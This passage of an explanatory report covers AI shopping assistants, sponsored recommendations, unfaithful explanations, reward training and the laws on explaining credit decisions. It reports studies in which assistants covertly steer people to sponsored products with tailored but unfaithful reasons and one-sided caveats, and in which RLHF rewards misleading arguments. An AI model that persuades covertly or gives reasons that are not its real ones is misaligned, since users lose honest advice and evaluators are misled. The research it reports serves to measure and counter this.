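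Users can sometimes protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When they did, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1.0% of the time, and the OpenAI models never recommended it. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. Asking for a table works less well when products differ in ways a table can't easily show, and it protects only people who think to ask.

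### What shoppers chose and what they noticed

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect on people's choices. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, having secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

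| How the service promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

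Chat alone made little difference, since people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time by chance. The persuasive text accounted for most of the effect. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by 5.7 points, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

Anyone who reported no bias scored zero for accuracy, and only 22.3% of people in the openly persuasive chat reported any. Most of those who did could say which books the assistant had promoted. A low score in the group with labels doesn't mean people overlooked the labels, since someone could have seen "Sponsored" beside a book and still thought the assistant's advice was fair.

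The assistants' reasons were unfaithful in a way that readers could not detect from a single reply. In the openly persuasive chat, the assistants tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did other books. Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books could not have suited readers better on average. A reason such as "you'll love this because you enjoy slow mysteries" might be true, but sponsorship largely determined which books got one.

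The assistants also attached caveats to the other books 55 percentage points more often. These caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than praise was. The assistants rarely invented facts. Checking each statement about the recommended book would therefore have caught little of the bias.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants produced genuine conviction. But nobody had read the book yet, and a persuasive description raises expectations whether or not the book will meet them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive groups and by a nonsignificant 1.2 points in the search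 group.

An assistant can also steer people through its questions, before it gives any reasons. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 40% of them. A language model chose it 40% of the time after a neutral question, but 70% of the time after a question about the attribute that favoured the sponsor. The second question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. An assistant could then truthfully explain that the product matched what the shopper had asked for. Real shoppers might have volunteered the preferences that the assistant didn't ask about.

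People are unlikely to detect advertising in a chatbot's replies by noticing a general decline in their quality. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of ads inside chatbot replies, found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on some standard tests.

### Rewarding accuracy with the same methods

Training by reward may not always produce misleading explanations. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, and the increase in wrong answers that evaluators approved was much smaller than after RLHF. On the programming task, evaluators also became better at matching their confidence to the facts. On the reading task, the model's arguments became less convincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward covered only the answer, not the argument for it.

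Developers often can't check correctness directly, but they can delay the rating until the customer knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so an assistant that raises false hopes gets a high score. In RLHS, a simulated customer buys a product, learns whether it meets her needs and only then gives a rating. The simulated outcome may be inaccurate, but the assistant's reply can't distort it, so exaggeration no longer earns a reward.

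They then had 200 people shop, each with the help of one of two models. The table shows the average benefit, where an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. A customer who pays $1,000 for an 8K television when another costs $800 scores 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
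| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Training on delayed ratings also helped somewhat beyond shopping. On separate tests for invented facts, the model trained this way averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary RLHF.

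Other researchers are trying to improve the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward when another AI provides the feedback.

The customer never finds out whether the assistant recommended a television for its 8K resolution or because the maker had paid, so even a delayed rating can't reflect the difference. Rewarding good purchases should therefore make explanations more factual and more effective without necessarily making them faithful. Training for faithfulness requires a reward that compares the explanation with what changes the model's answer, like the one Cheah and colleagues used.

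A company must also want to use such a reward. A shop that refunds returned goods loses money when customers regret their purchases, so delayed ratings would serve its interests as well as theirs. An operator that earns a commission on every sale its assistant makes, and keeps it even when the customer is disappointed, has a business reason to go on using immediate ratings.

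## Rules and arrangements that hold explainers to the facts

The argument that explanations drift towards the explainer's interests depends on all three of its premises, so a remedy only has to remove one. A rule can limit which reasons the explainer may choose, an outsider can check the reasons given, or the explainer can be paid the same whatever the recipient does next.

### Limiting the choice of reasons

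Regulation B, which implements the American law against discrimination in lending, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must give her specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Under the rule's wording, quoted in a bankers' forum thread called *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't say only that she fell short of its qualifying score or internal standards.

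The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. This puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score enough to be a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

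It also covers decisions made in stages, where a lender might otherwise describe a stage that didn't matter:

| How the lender reached the refusal | Where its reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the automated score | The factors in the score |
| She passed the score, but a loan officer refused her | The officer's review, even if the score used the same facts |
| Her score fell in a grey band, and an officer then refused her | Both stages |
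| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, meant automatic refusal | That fact |

The lender still doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. Such a notice can be accurate but help her little in predicting what the lender would decide if her circumstances changed.

The lender also keeps some freedom to choose which reasons it gives. The commentary advises against giving more than four, so the lender could list all three facts that counted against the applicant with 630 points: her card balance, short credit history and address. But the lender can choose between several methods of ranking the factors, and her address may be a principal reason under one method but not another.

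In 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in Circular 2022-03, holding that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on a sample form if that wasn't the real reason. The agency withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the second at the same time (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules*, 2025).

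The withdrawals did not change Regulation B or its commentary, and neither makes an exception for complex models. The warning about sample forms also remains in the notes to the forms. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules, shows the note in the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, which it last checked in August 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders therefore have the same duty as before, but the agency has withdrawn its clearest statement of how that duty applies to machine learning.

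An applicant can't tell from her letter whether the lender has complied. A regulator that inspects the lender can examine the scoring system, and so can a court if she sues, but she would need a reason to suspect the letter before going to either.

### An explanation that contradicted the decision

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reports that the assessor told CK it had weighted certain socio-demographic facts about her equally. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

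An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose: the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify all this. A checker could run the disclosed formula on those cases. If it reproduced none of the scores, the company had disclosed the wrong formula, and if it reproduced all but CK's, the company had treated her differently.

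The Vienna court asked whether the GDPR entitled CK to enough information to verify the explanation. It warned that the right to an explanation would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice replied that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the calculation was complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one behind the refusal.

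This standard requires explanations to be faithful, and the Court also required them to be intelligible. It held that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and clear enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company can often choose among dozens of such explanations, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing.

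The Court's answer lets CK verify that the personal data are correct, but gives her no similar right to check the reasoning in the explanation herself. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule under which trade secrets normally prevailed.

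An official who holds the formula could also compare it with the explanation. The Vienna court asked about such a comparison, but the Court of Justice described the official's task only as balancing the two sides' interests. This kind of checking is slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

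### A new right with an uncertain start

The GDPR's right covers decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must give anyone significantly harmed by such a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already grants the right to an explanation.

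It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), but an amendment that July postponed the requirements for systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. In the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), the postponement covers the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems but doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On paper, the right has applied since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could reasonably argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then.

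The amended Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if they significantly change the design after that date. A private lender that leaves its 2026 model unchanged may therefore never owe an explanation under this article.

The words "clear and meaningful" plainly require an explanation to be intelligible, but whether they also require it to be faithful is open to interpretation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that they carry the meaning the Court of Justice gave to "meaningful information" in CK's case, which would require an explanation of what the company actually did. BEUC fears that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It wants a two-step procedure in which people first get an explanation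 and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the authority that supervises the market.

The second step can start only if the first succeeds, which is a problem if the explanation is false. CK knew something was wrong because the information showed good credit and the phone company had still refused her. A more convincing false explanation would have given her nothing to complain about. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published a more general concern that Article 86 will have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR's right and covers only high-risk systems.

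### Describing first and adapting afterwards

These laws require one text that is both accurate and easy to read. Herman proposed producing it in two steps. The developer first chooses a readable form, such as a decision tree, and builds the version that matches the model as closely as possible, regardless of length. The developer then shortens or rewords it to suit its readers. Software can score the first step by comparing outputs, so people's preferences can't influence the score, and researchers need volunteers only for the second step.

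Building a full decision tree and then shortening it lets someone compare the two versions. Suppose the full tree agrees with a lender's model on 96% of applicants and the shortened one on 89%. Shortening the tree lowered its fidelity by 7 percentage points, and a checker can find the applicants on whom only the shorter tree disagrees with the model. If the developer had built the short tree directly, nobody would know how much of its error came from shortening.

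Herman's alternative is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that selects the explanation. A term called user conviction, *C*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the reader trusts her own judgement over the explanation. For a single case, added to an ordinary squared error, it gives

loss = (*e* − *m*)² + *C* × (*e* − *u*)²

where *m* is the model's output, *u* is what the reader expects and *e* is the output that the explanation implies. The loss is smallest when

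*e* = (*m* + *C* × *u*) / (1 + *C*)

If the model puts the risk of default at 0.9 and the reader expects 0.3, the explanation implies a risk of 0.9 when *C* = 0, 0.7 when *C* = 0.5, and 0.6 when *C* = 1. The formula makes the explanation less faithful by design, but by a stated amount that the developer can reduce. Herman acknowledged that recording what each reader knows would be expensive, and that any trait missing from the formula would still bias the result.

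Herman was worried about researchers who flatter their readers by accident. A lender with something to hide could follow the two steps and cut the branch that mentions addresses. The branch would still be in the full version as evidence against the lender, but that helps only if the lender has to keep the full version and show it to someone. The lender also chooses the form of the first step, and a tree and a weighted sum can describe the same model differently.

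### Models that need no separate explanation

If people can read the model, they can check a stated reason against it directly. This is a large part of Rudin's case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. For example, Rudin and other researchers derived a set of rules from Florida arrest records. The rules predict that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On those records, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 facts about a defendant.

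The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well than complex ones, so they would lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a lender with 100,000 applicants a year replaces a model that is right about 90% of them with a readable one that is right about 89%. The lender would make about 1,000 more mistakes a year, including turning away some good borrowers. An applicant might sensibly prefer the more accurate model, even though she can't read it.

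Rudin replies that a simple model often loses little or no accuracy when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, as they are for loans. Many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. A simple model can also prevent mistakes that a comparison of accuracy leaves out. A clerk who mistypes one of 130 entries may never notice, but a defendant can easily check the entries for a model that uses only age and number of offences.

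The reply is persuasive for loans and bail, although matching COMPAS is a modest achievement because rearrest is hard for any model to predict. It is weaker for photographs or free text, where the inputs are pixels and words. Rudin's suggested rules allow for this difference. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would at least show how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

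Companies have a commercial reason to resist readable models, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. A lender that uses a short table of points can still choose which line to quote if it keeps the table secret. And after the ruling in CK's case, a European company can't meet its duty to explain a decision just by sending a formula, so even a readable model may need some explaining.

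### Disclosing or changing the reward

Disclosing a payment warns the recipient to be careful but doesn't change the explainer's reward. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning together had no statistically significant effect on how often people chose sponsored books. A label may do little because "Sponsored" doesn't show how much the payment mattered. A shop that ranks products by score multiplied by bid could instead write, "This tent would have been tenth without the seller's payment." This would be a counterfactual explanation of the whole ranking, shown in the same place as the line about sleeping bags. The shop can calculate the tent's unpaid position from numbers it already has. An experiment could test whether shoppers would respond to the explanation.

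A stricter approach forbids advisers from letting rewards influence their advice. In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular warning that comparison sites could break the law by steering people towards financial products that paid the site more because of those payments. Forvis Mazars also lists this circular among the withdrawals of May 2025.

Lenders could also have someone else write the explanation. The commentary on Regulation B already allows an outside party to send a refusal notice. The lender isn't liable for that party's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information in time and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent errors. An outsider who earns a flat fee for each letter has no reason to steer the applicant towards a consolidation loan. But a separate company isn't necessarily neutral. Dun & Bradstreet was separate from the phone company that refused CK, but its business was selling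 assessments, and it fought to keep its method secret.

### Auditors with access, and who pays them

An auditor who can examine both a lender's model and its refusal letters can detect selective reporting that no single letter reveals. Suppose she takes 500 refusals and ranks the factors in each by a method she fixed in advance. The applicant's address and card balance each rank among the top four factors in 200 cases. If the letters mention the card balance in 185 of its 200 cases but the address in only 15, the lender is probably avoiding mention of addresses, even if every letter is true.

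The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* examined four reports from the first round, covering August 2023 to June 2024, and compared how the accounting firms EY and KPMG checked three of the law's requirements:

| Requirement | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the period |
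| No ads based on profiling for users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in identifying minors, without a method or figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of open EU proceedings |
| No ads targeted by profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data | Tested that software blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

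Most of these checks establish that a control exists, and none tests faithfulness. The auditing firms followed a general assurance standard whose techniques, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, come from financial auditing and are meant to confirm that controls exist. Unlike a bookkeeping control, which will usually work tomorrow if it works today, a recommender keeps changing as it retrains. A list of approved targeting options also can't show whether the platform's model reaches the same people in another way, for instance by inferring an illness from what they watch.

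*Beyond the Checkbox* also points out that an audit can be circular, because the auditor may rely on what the platform says about its own system. TikTok's false statements about comments show that what a platform says can be wrong. The public versions of the reports leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have done more technical work than outsiders can see.

The firms' conclusions were also inconsistent. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it couldn't be sure, whereas the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If this pattern continues, a platform will get a better report from an auditor who says less about what remains unknown, and the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The paper calls the danger "audit capture". This is a risk rather than a finding, and KPMG's willingness to criticise a client is some evidence against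 it.

The incentive grows the longer the auditor hopes to keep the client. Suppose a firm earns €1 million a year from a platform and expects five more years of work. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the firm 0.2 × €5 million = €1 million on average, a full year's fee. If the law made platforms change auditors every year, the firm would have no future fees from that platform to lose, although it might still worry about how other platforms would see it. Each new firm would also have to learn a complicated system from the beginning. *Beyond the Checkbox* mentions rotation, publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected alternatives. A publicly funded auditor would not depend on the platform's fees, but would need a budget and engineers able to test the models directly.
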